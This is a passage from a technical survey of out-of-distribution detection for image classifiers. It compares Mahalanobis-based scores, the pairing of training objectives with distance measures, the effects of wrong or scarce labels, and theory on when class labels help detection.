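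Results on ImageNet vary but are compatible with this. For a ConvNeXtV2-B, Müller and Hein found that replacing the class-wise distance with the relative one lowered FPR95 on NINCO, a near-OOD set, from 30.3% to 28.1% but raised it on textures from 30.4% to 33.2%. For a ResNet-50, it raised the average FPR95 over five OOD datasets from 49.5% to 62.5%. Across their 44 models, average FPR95 was 42.5% for the class-wise distance and 41.8% for the relative one, so the large gains on the DNA data don't carry over to ImageNet.

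Linderman and colleagues model the classes as clusters and allow a new input to come from an unseen cluster. If the classes share a covariance, have many examples and are far apart relative to their width, the probability that the input comes from an unseen cluster depends on almost the same quantity as the relative distance.

### Mahalanobis++

Mahalanobis++ is the class-wise distance computed on L2-normalized embeddings, which did better than the raw distance in the comparison with nearest neighbours. Müller and Hein's explanation is that a shared Gaussian model leaves little room for length to vary. In high dimensions, the lengths of Gaussian vectors with mean μ and covariance Σ cluster closely around

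$$\sqrt{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)+\lVert\mu\rVert^2}.$$

The actual lengths in SwinV2-B, an image transformer with 1,024-entry embeddings, varied far more than that. Classes with widely varying lengths have larger variances, which a shared covariance can't represent.

Müller and Hein measured the mismatch by comparing each class's variance with the shared variance in random directions. For SwinV2-B, the mean squared relative difference was 0.26 before normalization and 0.12 after, so the root-mean-square difference fell from about 51% to 35%. For a ViT-B/16 from the "augreg" family, one of the few models that normalization did not help, the mean squared relative difference was 0.05 both before and after.

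A better fit also spreads false alarms more evenly across classes. With SwinV2-B and a threshold that accepts 95% of ID images, the rejected test images came from 634 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes under the raw distance and 728 under the normalized distance. Normalization also lowered this model's FPR95 on NINCO from 58.2% to 31.3%. With CIFAR-100 as ID data, it lowered the average FPR95 over eight models from 52.5% to 44.1%.

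Normalization also makes the class-wise distance preferable to the relative distance on average. With normalization, the class-wise distance had an average FPR95 of 34.9%, while that of the relative distance fell only from 41.8% to 38.9%. Both terms in the relative distance tend to grow with the length of the embedding, so subtracting one from the other may already remove some of the effect of length. For the ordinary ResNets, normalization made the relative distance worse, raising FPR95 from 62.5% to 70.4% for ResNet-50.

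### MahaVar

The class-wise score keeps only the distance to the nearest class. *MahaVar* uses the distances to all the others as well. An ID input is usually close to one class mean and far from the rest, whereas an OOD input tends to be about equally far from many of them. The variance of the distances across classes is therefore higher for ID inputs. The method subtracts a multiple of it from the Mahalanobis++ score:

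$$s(h)=\min_c d_c(h)-\alpha\,\mathrm{Var}_c\bigl[d_c(h)\bigr],$$

where $d_c(h)$ is the squared Mahalanobis distance from the normalized embedding to the mean of class c.

Suppose there are four classes. An ID input has distances 20, 60, 60 and 60, and an OOD input has 20, 30, 30 and 40. Both are 20 from the nearest class, so Mahalanobis++ gives them the same score. But the variances of their distances are 300 and 50, and subtracting α times the variance from the nearest distance, with α = 0.05, gives scores of 5 and 17.5.

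The theory behind this assumes partial neural collapse, with tight classes and equally spaced means. It guarantees that ID inputs have a higher variance than an OOD input whose embedding is nearly perpendicular to every class mean. The guarantee doesn't cover an OOD image that the encoder maps onto a class mean.

Average results on the OpenOOD v1.5 datasets were:

| ID data | Measure | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis++ | MahaVar |
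|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, three models | AUROC | 0.802 | 0.878 | 0.886 |
| | FPR95 | 62.86% | 47.42% | 44.74% |
| CIFAR-100 | AUROC | 0.669 | 0.828 | 0.838 |
| | FPR95 | 90.68% | 70.33% | 68.03% |
| CIFAR-10 | AUROC | 0.881 | 0.908 | 0.911 |
| | FPR95 | 66.50% | 49.64% | 45.56% |

Most of the improvement comes from normalization. The variance adds about a point of AUROC or less, and used alone it scored only 0.599 on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, nearest neighbours still had the highest AUROC, at 0.918. The gain from the variance depends on the embedding having enough dimensions to space the class means evenly. On ImageNet, the gain was 1.2 points for ResNet-50 and for Swin-B, whose embeddings have more dimensions than there are classes. It was 0.3 points for ViT-B, whose embeddings have fewer, at 768.

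MahaVar's α was tuned on OOD validation images. For ImageNet, these came from OpenImage-O, which is also one of the five test datasets. The best values were between 0.05 and 0.1, and at 0.2 the validation AUROC of ResNet-50 fell from 0.928 to 0.893. A ratio-based variant without α did slightly better on ResNet-50, with 0.884 against 0.882, so the improvement there doesn't depend on tuning.

In the same experiments, replacing the Mahalanobis distance in Mahalanobis++ with the Euclidean distance to the nearest class mean, which ignores the covariance, lowered the average AUROC on ImageNet only from 0.878 to 0.874. For these three supervised classifiers, normalizing the embeddings mattered far more than using the covariance to rescale their directions. The result might differ for an encoder trained without labels, since the high-variance directions that distort the Euclidean distance in SSD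 come from a contrastive embedding scored against a single centre.

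## Experiments that vary the training objective and the distance together

To test whether the best distance depends on the encoder, researchers have to train several encoders and score each one with several distances. Keshtmand et al. and Sinhamahapatra et al. did this in 2022, using encoders trained with and without labels.

### Three encoders, two scores

Keshtmand and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 with cross-entropy, MoCo and SupCon. All three encoders had a normalized output of 128 entries and trained for 300 epochs with the same batch size, optimizer and image alterations. The first score was a kernel density estimate, which uses no labels. The other was a Mahalanobis distance with a separate mean and covariance for each class. AUROC was:

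| ID and OOD data | Score | Cross-entropy | MoCo | SupCon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100 | Kernel density | 0.883 | 0.576 | 0.882 |
| | Class-wise Mahalanobis | 0.875 | 0.784 | 0.902 |
| CIFAR-10 vs SVHN | Kernel density | 0.950 | 0.574 | 0.962 |
| | Class-wise Mahalanobis | 0.891 | 0.908 | 0.950 |
| CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10 | Kernel density | 0.726 | 0.569 | 0.736 |
| | Class-wise Mahalanobis | 0.731 | 0.614 | 0.746 |
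| CIFAR-100 vs SVHN | Kernel density | 0.853 | 0.567 | 0.828 |
| | Class-wise Mahalanobis | 0.858 | 0.828 | 0.818 |
| Average of all 16 pairs | Kernel density | 0.877 | 0.544 | 0.867 |
| | Class-wise Mahalanobis | 0.891 | 0.862 | 0.908 |

The other 12 pairs involve three greyscale datasets: handwritten digits (MNIST), clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and Japanese characters (KMNIST).

The ranking of the encoders depended on the scoring method. Cross-entropy had the highest average with kernel density, and SupCon had the highest with the Mahalanobis distance. MoCo was close to chance with kernel density, but with the Mahalanobis distance it was within three points of cross-entropy.

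Keshtmand and colleagues' explanation for this is that contrastive training makes the embeddings vary in many directions, and scoring without labels can't distinguish the directions that matter from the rest. Scoring with labels identifies the directions that separate the classes, so contrastive encoders should gain more from labels than a cross-entropy encoder does.

The gain averaged 32 points for MoCo but only four for SupCon, and more than half of SupCon's gain came from the two pairs with Fashion-MNIST as ID data. On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, the class-wise score made SupCon slightly worse and cross-entropy six points worse. So the main result to explain is MoCo's failure with kernel density.

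The paper also concludes that training without labels can compete with supervised training on far-OOD data, but this holds only for some dataset pairs and depends on the evaluation metric. On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, MoCo with the Mahalanobis distance had a higher AUROC than cross-entropy but a worse FPR95 (40.8% compared with 28.3%). With CIFAR-100 as ID data and handwritten digits as OOD data, its AUROC was 0.398, which is worse than guessing.

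### Labels or covariance scaling?

A standard kernel density estimate treats all directions alike, while the Mahalanobis distance rescales them. MoCo's improvement could therefore come from the labels, the rescaling, or both.

SSD separates the two, because it rescales the directions without using labels in training or scoring. Its AUROC on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 was 0.906. Sehwag and colleagues also list a result of 0.892 for CSI without labels, which doesn't rescale directions. For contrastive encoders trained without labels, the results on this pair are:

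| | Directions treated alike | Directions rescaled by variance |
|---|---|---|
| No labels in scoring | MoCo, kernel density: 0.576; CSI: 0.892 | SSD: 0.906 |
| Labels in scoring | no figure from these studies | MoCo, class-wise Mahalanobis: 0.784 |

Good detection with such an encoder therefore does not require labels in scoring. SSD beat MoCo with class-wise scoring by 12 points on this pair, and also beat it on the other three CIFAR and SVHN pairs. Covariance scaling is not strictly necessary either, since CSI did nearly as well as SSD on this pair, though CSI benefits from its extra training on rotated images.

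These comparisons cross set-ups that differ in other ways:

- **Layer.** SSD reads the encoder's output before the projection head, which has 2,048 entries. Keshtmand and colleagues use the 128 entries to which the contrastive loss applies directly.
- **Temperature.** SSD uses 0.5 and the MoCo encoder 0.07, and SSD's detection got worse at lower temperatures. So did the accuracy of a classifier on the same embeddings, which fell from 90.5% at 0.5 to 86.9% at 0.1.
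- **Training.** SSD trained for 500 epochs in batches of 512, the MoCo encoder for 300 in batches of 256. Sehwag and colleagues found that both settings matter for detecting CIFAR-100 images.

The bandwidth of the kernel density estimate could also be responsible, and Keshtmand and colleagues don't report it. On normalized embeddings, a Gaussian kernel with a wide bandwidth scores an input roughly by its average cosine with the training embeddings, which equals its dot product with their mean. MoCo spreads embeddings in all directions, so their mean can be close to zero and carry little information. A narrower bandwidth would give more weight to the nearest training images and might do much better.

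The MoCo results provide some evidence that rescaling helps. On CIFAR-100, the class-wise score raised AUROC against SVHN from 0.567 to 0.828, even though the classes overlap heavily in the MoCo space and labels therefore add little useful information. The gain more likely came from the covariance.

Estimating a separate covariance for each class may also have lowered the class-wise score. If the true variance were 1 in all 128 directions, estimates from the 500 training images of a CIFAR-100 class would range from about 0.24 to 2.27. These errors may partly explain why MoCo reached only 0.614 on CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, compared with 0.696 for SSD.

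A direct test would score one MoCo encoder with a single centre and with class centres, each with and without a shared covariance. It would also compare several bandwidths and both layers.

The choice of label-free training objective also affects detection. Sehwag and colleagues replaced SimCLR's loss with rotation prediction, which trains the network to predict how far an image has been turned. With CIFAR-10 as ID data, AUROC fell from 0.996 to 0.979 against SVHN, but from 0.906 to 0.812 against CIFAR-100. With CIFAR-100 as ID data and CIFAR-10 as OOD data, it fell from 0.696 to 0.501. A weak result from one label-free encoder is therefore poor evidence about label-free training in general.

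### Varying the number of centres

Sinhamahapatra and colleagues come closer to the missing test by varying the centres and the distance on the same encoders. They trained ResNet-50 encoders with cross-entropy, SimCLR and SupCon on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100. They grouped the training embeddings by class, into one cluster, or into 5, 10, 15 or more clusters without labels. For each grouping, they measured the cosine similarity to the centre and the Mahalanobis distance.

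SimCLR did best with a single cluster and the Mahalanobis distance in almost all cases. Cosine similarity did poorly with the same encoder and a single cluster, so the covariance produced the improvement without labels or extra clusters. A plausible reason is that the features of different kinds of images point in different directions, and their mean direction describes none of them well. The Mahalanobis distance can account for that spread.

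With one centre per class, the order reversed and cosine similarity always beat the Mahalanobis distance. The paper attributes this to the difficulty of using the Mahalanobis distance in high dimensions. The formula uses a separate covariance for each cluster, so adding clusters leaves fewer images for estimating each covariance. The Mahalanobis distance generally performed worse as the number of clusters grew, which is consistent with this explanation.

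The result is therefore evidence against separate covariances in high dimensions, but is less informative about class-wise Mahalanobis distances with a shared covariance. In the *MahaVar* experiments on ImageNet, a shared covariance did slightly better than ignoring the covariance. Embedding length may also contribute to the result, since cosine similarity ignores it and the paper's Mahalanobis formula uses unnormalized embeddings.

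The best encoder changed with the ID data. With CIFAR-10 as ID and CIFAR-100 as OOD, Sinhamahapatra and colleagues reproduced SimCLR's strong result with one cluster. With CIFAR-100 as ID, cross-entropy with class centres and cosine similarity was better than either contrastive method. With a smaller ResNet-18, AUROC was much lower overall and SimCLR beat both supervised encoders. They conclude that there is "no clear winner", and several combinations often performed similarly.

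They also tried a separate threshold for each cluster, because the SupCon clusters differ so much in size. A single global threshold was slightly better in most cases. They suggest that the clusters overlap enough for one threshold to suffice.

### Substitute, coarse and scarce labels

A detector without labels can still use several centres if a clustering method such as k-means groups the data. For CIFAR-10, Sinhamahapatra and colleagues found that ten k-means groups worked almost as well as the ten true classes. This is unsurprising for SupCon, because the groups largely reproduce the classes its encoder learned from labels. SimCLR with the Mahalanobis distance did best when all the data formed one cluster, even though it has more use for substitute labels because it trains without real ones.

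With cosine similarity, using more clusters did help SimCLR. Performance improved up to slightly more than ten clusters on CIFAR-10 and was still rising at the largest number tested on CIFAR-100. A Gaussian mixture model, which lets clusters have different shapes, did slightly better than k-means when both used the Mahalanobis distance. More clusters helped the supervised encoder of Sehwag and colleagues, but not their contrastive encoders. Whether clustering helps therefore depends on both the encoder and the distance.

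Coarse labels are another intermediate case. They hurt supervised detectors in the SSD experiments, but those experiments used an unusually hard version. Sehwag and colleagues merged consecutive CIFAR-10 classes in the dataset's order, which grouped birds with cats and frogs with horses, so the network had to assign the same label to images with little in common.

Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2024), in *A noisy elephant in the room*, tested more natural groups of classes. They applied 20 detectors to classifiers trained on the same CIFAR-100 images with either 100 fine or 20 broad classes. The best nearest-neighbour AUROC was 0.833 with the fine labels and 0.842 with the broad ones. The best Mahalanobis AUROC was 0.801 with both. Most of their OOD datasets were far from CIFAR-100, so fine labels might still help with near-OOD data.

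Scarce labels make the covariance hard to estimate. In *STEP*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues had only 250 labelled images for CIFAR-10 and 400 for CIFAR-100, plus a large unlabelled pool. They trained a DenseNet with SimCLR on all the images, then used the labelled ones to estimate the class means and a shared covariance. With 250 images, the estimated variance is nonzero in at most 249 directions.

Their remedy is to learn a linear projection of the embeddings. The method connects each image to its 12 nearest neighbours by Mahalanobis distance. It then pushes random pairs apart and penalizes neighbours that move further apart than they were before. The OOD score is the Euclidean distance to the nearest class mean after projection. With CIFAR-10 as ID data, AUROC was:

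| Score | Resized Tiny ImageNet | Resized LSUN |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 0.910 | 0.935 |
| Projection without the penalty | 0.796 | 0.804 |
| Full method | 0.956 | 0.991 |

Even with 250 labels, the Mahalanobis distance worked fairly well, but the unlabelled training pool contained the OOD images later used for testing, so SimCLR had already learned to tell them apart from CIFAR-10 images. A detector would not have this advantage on OOD data that first appears after training. Zhou and colleagues also tested on OOD datasets that were absent from training, and performance stayed high. But the example they describe is a small change, which replaces resized Tiny ImageNet images with cropped ones.

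*STEP* has few images known to be ID. It can't estimate a single mean and covariance from its unlabelled images, the way SSD does, because they include both ID and OOD images.

### Wrong labels

Labels are often wrong, and the errors can affect both training and scoring. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues trained 396 classifiers with three architectures on correct and incorrect labels. Some of the errors came from human annotators and others were artificial. Al Azad and Ibrahim (2025), in *Tackling the Noisy Elephant in the Room*, tested fewer detectors and added a method designed for wrong labels. With CIFAR-10 as ID data, AUROC was:

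| Study | Wrong labels | Nearest neighbours | Mahalanobis | Maximum softmax probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humblot-Renaux and colleagues | none | 0.936 | 0.961 | 0.913 |
| | 9%, human errors | 0.901 | 0.879 | 0.852 |
| | 40%, human errors | 0.863 | 0.867 | 0.825 |
| Al Azad and Ibrahim | none | 0.958 | 0.829 | 0.901 |
| | 40%, human errors | 0.929 | 0.806 | 0.855 |
| | 50%, random errors | 0.884 | 0.807 | 0.744 |

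All three detectors got worse, even with 9% of the labels wrong. With 40% wrong, both distances did better than the softmax score in the 2024 study, but the Mahalanobis distance did worse than the softmax score in the 2025 study. The 2024 figures are optimistic because each comes from the best combination of architecture, random start and stopping point for that detector. They are also medians over seven OOD datasets, while the 2025 figures are averages.

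The studies disagree about which distance is better. In the 2025 study, nearest neighbours led by 12 points when 40% of the labels were wrong, while in the 2024 study the two distances were about equal. The nearest-neighbour detector in the 2025 study used a SupCon encoder, but a related nearest-neighbour method on a cross-entropy encoder did equally well, at 0.928, so SupCon doesn't seem to explain the gap. Normalization might explain it, because the standard Mahalanobis method uses raw embeddings.

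The 2025 study also reports AUROCs of about 0.48 for SSD+ and 0.49 for CIDER with correct labels. Other researchers found that both methods work well on CIFAR-10, so these baselines probably failed. These results are not evidence that SSD+ or CIDER is especially sensitive to wrong labels.

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues traced much of the softmax score's poor performance to misclassified ID images. These images have low class probabilities, as OOD images do, and the score separated the two groups no better than chance. Wrong labels lead to more misclassified images, which makes ID and OOD images harder to separate. The Mahalanobis distance was one of only four detectors with a median AUROC of at least 0.6 on this comparison. Nearest neighbours did not exceed 0.55, so measuring distance in the embedding space doesn't solve the problem by itself.

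Wrong labels do less harm to class means than one might expect. Suppose a share ε of the labels is wrong, the errors are random, and all C classes are equally common. If the embeddings stay fixed, the mean of the images labelled c becomes

$$\tilde\mu_c=\mu_0+\Bigl(1-\varepsilon-\frac{\varepsilon}{C-1}\Bigr)(\mu_c-\mu_0),$$

where $\mu_0$ is the overall mean. For ten classes and ε = 0.4, the factor is 0.56. Each class mean moves 44% of the way to the overall mean but stays in the same direction from it. Errors of this kind move the class-wise score towards a single-reference score, which can still work. In practice the encoder has learned from the same wrong labels, so the embeddings also change.

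Humblot-Renaux and colleagues estimated the class statistics from either the whole training set, with its wrong labels, or a much smaller validation set with correct labels (1,000 images for CIFAR-10). The training set gave better detection for both the class-wise and the relative Mahalanobis distance, and they conclude that quantity often matters more than quality. But the two sets also differ in how well they can estimate a covariance, which depends more on having many images than on having correct labels. Combining a covariance from the training set with class means from the validation set would separate the effect of the labels from that of covariance estimation.

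Al Azad and Ibrahim reduce the damage from wrong labels during training by estimating how often each class receives another class's label and correcting the loss accordingly. Their method, NOODLE, also penalizes the part of each embedding that lies outside a few main directions, usually as many as there are classes. With 50% of labels wrong, average FPR95 was 49.7% for the plain nearest-neighbour detector, 31.4% with a corrected loss and 27.3% with NOODLE. Correcting the loss therefore accounts for most of the improvement, although Al Azad and Ibrahim call existing corrections insufficient in their abstract. The best distance again varied with the dataset. NOODLE worked best with nearest neighbours on CIFAR-10 with human labelling errors, and with the Mahalanobis distance on CIFAR-100.

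### Larger benchmarks

Recent benchmarks cover more models and datasets, but they rarely cross encoders with distances. Genç, Özdemir and Akbaş (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification*, used the OpenOOD v1.5 datasets and trained a ResNet-18 with four losses that all use labels. One is the triplet loss, which takes an image a, another image p of its class and an image n of a different class:

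$$\mathcal{L}=\max\bigl(0,\ \lVert h_a-h_p\rVert^2-\lVert h_a-h_n\rVert^2+1\bigr).$$

The loss is zero once the image from the other class is far enough away. Another is a prototype loss, which turns the squared distances from an embedding to the class prototypes into probabilities. Average AUROC over five runs was:

| Training | Score | CIFAR-10, near and far | CIFAR-100, near and far | ImageNet-200, near and far |
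|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | class probabilities | 0.882, 0.910 | 0.809, 0.805 | 0.835, 0.912 |
| Prototype | probabilities from distances | 0.879, 0.913 | 0.800, 0.799 | 0.808, 0.897 |
| Triplet | distance to nearest training image | 0.889, 0.923 | 0.770, 0.805 | 0.744, 0.847 |

ImageNet-200 is a 200-class subset of ImageNet. The fourth loss, which trains the network to rank images of a class above all others, beat cross-entropy only on CIFAR-10.

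The triplet encoder with nearest neighbours detected out-of-distribution inputs well on CIFAR-10 but poorly on ImageNet-200. Its classification accuracy on ImageNet-200 was also low, at 68.1% compared with 86.7% for cross-entropy. Its embeddings were probably worse in general, because useful triplets are harder to find among many classes. The experiment therefore doesn't show that nearest-neighbour scoring fails with more classes. Genç and colleagues paired each loss with its own kind of score, and they acknowledge that their results describe these pairings and can't isolate the effect of the loss.

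We can't conclude much about distance scores from the prototype result either, because the probabilities depend only on differences between squared distances. An input at squared distances of 1 and 5 from two prototypes gets the same probabilities as one at 101 and 105.

*A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (2025) tests many pretrained transformers, including some trained without labels, with ImageNet as the ID data. The relative Mahalanobis distance usually beat the standard class-wise one, with the largest gains for models that had no further training on ImageNet. Their training is less likely to have suppressed variation unrelated to the ImageNet classes, and the relative distance cancels much of that variation. So the best distance again depends on the encoder. But both distances use class labels, so the comparison doesn't test whether scoring needs them.

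*Evaluating Self-Supervised Learning in Medical Imaging* (2024) found that the class-wise Mahalanobis distance consistently beat energy and softmax scores. The benchmark takes its OOD images from other medical domains or imaging methods, which should make them fairly easy to detect. The result supports using distances over classifier outputs in that setting, but the paper doesn't compare the class-wise distance with the distance to a single centre, which is needed to judge the value of labels.

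### Evidence for each pairing

The AUROC figures below come from different set-ups, so differences between rows don't measure the effect of the pairing alone.

| Encoder and distance | Evidence | Main confounds |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, kernel density | Keshtmand and colleagues: average 0.877 over 16 pairs | unknown bandwidth |
| Cross-entropy, cosine to class centres | Sinhamahapatra and colleagues: best combination on CIFAR-100 | the competing Mahalanobis distance used separate covariances; lost to SimCLR with a smaller network |
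| MoCo, kernel density | Keshtmand and colleagues: average 0.544 | unknown bandwidth, low temperature, choice of layer |
| MoCo, class-wise Mahalanobis | Keshtmand and colleagues: average 0.862 | adds labels and covariance scaling together |
| SimCLR, Mahalanobis with one centre | Sehwag and colleagues: 0.906 on CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100; Sinhamahapatra and colleagues: best choice for SimCLR | more centres also mean noisier covariances |
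| SimCLR with 250 labels, learned projection | Zhou and colleagues, *STEP*: 0.956 on resized Tiny ImageNet | OOD test images in the training pool |
| SupCon, class-wise Mahalanobis | Keshtmand and colleagues: average 0.908, the highest of their six combinations | separate covariances; much of the gain over kernel density came from Fashion-MNIST |
| SupCon, nearest neighbours, wrong labels | Al Azad and Ibrahim: 0.958 with correct labels, 0.884 with 50% wrong | failed SSD+ and CIDER baselines |
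| Triplet loss, nearest neighbours | Genç and colleagues: ahead of cross-entropy on CIFAR-10, far behind on ImageNet-200 | a different score for each loss; low classification accuracy |

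## Theory of what is lost when labels are left out

Most experiments that compare encoders trained with and without labels also change something else, so they can't show when labels matter. Two theories address the question directly. A graph-based theory from 2024 bounds how much labels can improve detection, and an information-theoretic argument from 2025 describes encoders that keep no information about the classes. The two theories start from nearly opposite assumptions about what an encoder learns without labels.

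### Labels as extra edges in a graph

Du, Sun and Li (2024), in *When and How Does In-Distribution Label Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, start with a graph whose points are the ID images and all their altered copies, such as crops and blurred versions. Let T(x | x̄) be the probability that altering the original image x̄ produces x. Without labels, the weight of the edge between two points is the probability of producing both from the same original:

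$$w(x,x')=\mathbb{E}_{\bar x}\bigl[T(x\mid\bar x)\,T(x'\mid\bar x)\bigr].$$

Labels add a second term, which connects points whose originals belong to the same class:

$$w_{\text{lab}}(x,x')=\phi_u\,w(x,x')+\phi_l\sum_{c=1}^{C}q_c(x)\,q_c(x').$$

Here $q_c(x)$ is the probability that altering a random image of class c produces x, and $\phi_u$ and $\phi_l$ set the weight of the two terms.

The edge weights form a matrix with one row and one column per point. After rescaling the matrix so that well-connected points don't dominate, Du and colleagues take its k eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. A point's embedding consists of its k entries in these eigenvectors, each multiplied by the square root of the corresponding eigenvalue. Minimizing a contrastive loss gives the same solution without building this enormous matrix. The loss pulls matched pairs together, as SimCLR's does, but penalizes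 the squared similarity of other pairs instead of using a softmax.

Four images illustrate what the labels change: a cat on grass, a cat on a sofa, a dog on grass and a dog on a sofa. Suppose that without labels each image has weight 0.6 with itself, 0.3 with the image that shares its background, 0.1 with the image of the same animal and 0 with the remaining image. The largest eigenvalue is 1, and its eigenvector has the same value for all four images. The eigenvector that separates grass from sofa has eigenvalue 0.8, and the one that separates cats from dogs has 0.4. With k = 2, the embedding keeps only the top two eigenvectors, so it distinguishes the backgrounds but not the animals.

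If we add 0.5 to the weight between images of the same animal, including each image's weight with itself, and then rescale the rows to sum to one, the eigenvalue for cats against dogs rises to 0.7 and the one for grass against sofa falls to 0.4. The embedding then encodes the animal and drops the background.

An OOD image is not in this graph because the encoder never trains on it. Du and colleagues compute its similarity to every ID point and find the embedding that best reproduces those similarities. Suppose a fox on grass has similarity 0.3 to both grass images and 0 to the sofa images. Without labels, its embedding is only 6 degrees from those of the grass images. With labels, its embedding is midway between the two classes, 40 degrees from each, if the fox resembles cats and dogs equally.

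### A bound on the gain from labels

To measure how well an embedding separates ID from OOD inputs, Du and colleagues use the lowest error that any linear classifier could reach on the two groups. That error is hard to analyse, so they work with an upper bound on it. The gain from labels, G, is the upper bound without labels minus the upper bound with them. In simplified form, their theorem states that

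$$G\;\ge\;\frac{\kappa\,\phi_l}{N+M}\Bigl[1+\lVert A_{\text{OI}}\rVert^2\bigl(2N^2-\lVert A\rVert^2\bigr)\Bigr]\sum_{c=1}^{C}\lVert q_c\rVert^2,$$

where N and M are the numbers of ID and OOD points and κ is a positive constant. A is the rescaled matrix of edges among the ID points without labels, and $A_{\text{OI}}$ holds the similarities between OOD and ID points. The squared norm of a matrix is the sum of its squared entries.

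Du and colleagues read three conditions off this formula. Labels help most when:

1. the ID points have few connections without labels, so that $\lVert A\rVert$ is small;
2. the OOD points have strong connections to the ID points, which is their definition of near OOD;
3. the ID points have strong connections to the labelled images, so that the $q_c$ are large.

The main prediction comes from the second condition. If OOD data are far from the in-distribution data, an encoder trained without labels already separates the two, so labels add little.

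A simulation illustrates the theorem with three ID classes of 40 points each and two-dimensional embeddings. For near OOD data, the error was 0.09 without labels and 0 with them. For far OOD data, it was 0 in both cases. When the connections between OOD and ID points were strengthened further, the gain from using labels grew from 0.09 to 0.61, and the theorem's lower bound grew from 0.07 to 0.56. These values must describe the upper bound, not the error rate itself, because reversing a bad classifier's answers always brings its error to 0.5 or less.

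The theorem doesn't prove that labels reduce the true error. If labels lower an upper bound on the error from 0.30 to 0.20, the error could still have risen from 0.05 to 0.10. Du and colleagues argue that the bound and the error behave similarly, but the theorem compares only the bounds.

The proof also estimates the gain from its slope at $\phi_l=0$, so the estimate is most reliable when labels have little weight. In the simulation, $\phi_l$ was half as large as $\phi_u$.

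The first condition has almost no effect on the bound. The eigenvalues of the rescaled matrix lie between −1 and 1, so $\lVert A\rVert^2$ can't exceed N, and it is subtracted from 2N², which is 28,800 in the simulation (N = 120). When Du and colleagues made the ID connections sparser, $\lVert A\rVert$ fell from 1.20 to 1.16 and the gain rose from 0.09 to 0.14. That change in $\lVert A\rVert$ alters the bracket in the formula by far less than a hundredth of a percent. Sparsity may well matter, but the simplified bound doesn't explain why.

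The theorem's most restrictive assumption is that each $q_c$ is a combination of the leading eigenvectors of the graph *without* labels, which means that the unlabelled embedding already contains the class structure. The four-image example breaks this assumption, since the eigenvector that separates cats from dogs isn't among the leading two. The theorem therefore doesn't cover encoders that miss the classes entirely, which is where one would expect labels to matter most. Du and colleagues take the assumption from earlier work. On real data, they check only a different assumption, about the gap between eigenvalues.

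### Tests with a linear classifier and with nearest neighbours

For the main experiments, Du and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 for 200 epochs, once with the label terms in the loss and once without. They then fitted a linear classifier to distinguish the embeddings of ID images from those of an OOD dataset, using 75% of the OOD images for fitting and the rest for testing. With CIFAR-100 as ID data, labels raised AUROC from 0.859 to 0.890 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.9996 to 0.9997 on SVHN.

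The contrast fits the theory, but detection on SVHN had no room to improve, because a classifier that has seen tens of thousands of house numbers will recognize more of them with almost any encoder. A real detector doesn't have examples of the OOD data it will meet, and Lee and Kang's experiments showed that classifiers fitted to such examples carry over poorly to other datasets. Du and colleagues also ran a more realistic test, in which they fitted the linear classifier on 300,000 unrelated images. Labels then raised AUROC on CIFAR-10 by 12.3 points, but only to 0.677.

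The paper's appendix has results for a distance score, the distance to the 25th nearest neighbour. AUROC without and with labels in training was:

| OOD data | CIFAR-10 as ID | CIFAR-100 as ID |
|---|---|---|
| The other CIFAR dataset (near) | 0.820, 0.909 | 0.586, 0.743 |
| SVHN | 0.881, 0.978 | 0.939, 0.863 |
| Textures | 0.783, 0.929 | 0.617, 0.811 |
| Places365 | 0.869, 0.927 | 0.707, 0.853 |
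| LSUN, resized | 0.859, 0.928 | 0.579, 0.859 |
| LSUN, cropped | 0.932, 0.950 | 0.755, 0.832 |

With this score, labels also improved detection of far OOD data. On CIFAR-10 the gain was 9 points for near OOD data and averaged 8 for far, and on CIFAR-100 it was 16 and 12. The largest gain in the table, 28 points, was on resized LSUN, a far-OOD set. The gains for near and far data differ much less here than in the tests with a linear classifier, probably because nearest neighbours start well below a perfect score on far OOD data. A nearest-neighbour distance depends on every direction of the embedding, so it benefits when training removes irrelevant ones. A linear classifier has less need of this because it can find the one direction that separates two datasets.

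The exception is SVHN against CIFAR-100, where labels lowered AUROC by almost 8 points. The theory doesn't predict a loss that large, but such a loss would make sense if supervised training discarded features that distinguish house numbers from photographs.

Some of the gains may also come from starting with a weak unlabelled encoder. That encoder scored 0.820 and 0.586 on the two near-OOD pairs, while SSD, also without labels, reached 0.906 and 0.696 with a larger network, longer training and a Mahalanobis distance. On CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, SSD came close to the 0.909 that Du and colleagues got with labels.

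### Label blindness

Yang and colleagues, who introduced the adjacent OOD test, consider the case that the graph theorem excludes. Their argument uses two quantities from information theory. The entropy H(a) measures how uncertain a is, and four equally likely values have an entropy of 2 bits. The mutual information

$$I(a;b)=H(a)-H(a\mid b)$$

is the amount by which knowing b reduces the uncertainty about a. It is zero when a and b are independent.

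Suppose each photograph in a dataset shows one of four people with one of four expressions, and all 16 combinations are equally common. An encoder trains on a task that depends only on who the person is. An embedding that records only the person solves the task with 2 bits, while one that also records the expression takes 4 bits and solves it equally well. Both are *sufficient* for the task, but only the 2-bit embedding is *minimal*.

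Yang and colleagues assume that training minimizes the information bottleneck loss,

$$\mathcal{L}=I(x;z)-\beta\,I(z;y),$$

where x is the input, z the embedding, y the answer to the training task and β a constant. The first term is the cost of storing information and the second rewards information that is useful for the task. The embedding that records only the person has a loss of 2 − 2β, and the one that records both has 4 − 2β. Training therefore prefers the first and drops the expression.

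The theorem generalizes this to any input made of two independent parts, $x_1$ and $x_2$, where the training task depends only on $x_1$. Any sufficient embedding $z$ that minimizes the loss then has $I(x_2;z)=0$. All sufficient embeddings are equally useful for the task, so the loss is lowest when the embedding retains the least information, and retaining anything about $x_2$ would increase it. If the classes depend only on $x_2$, the embedding contains no information about them. Yang and colleagues call this strict label blindness.

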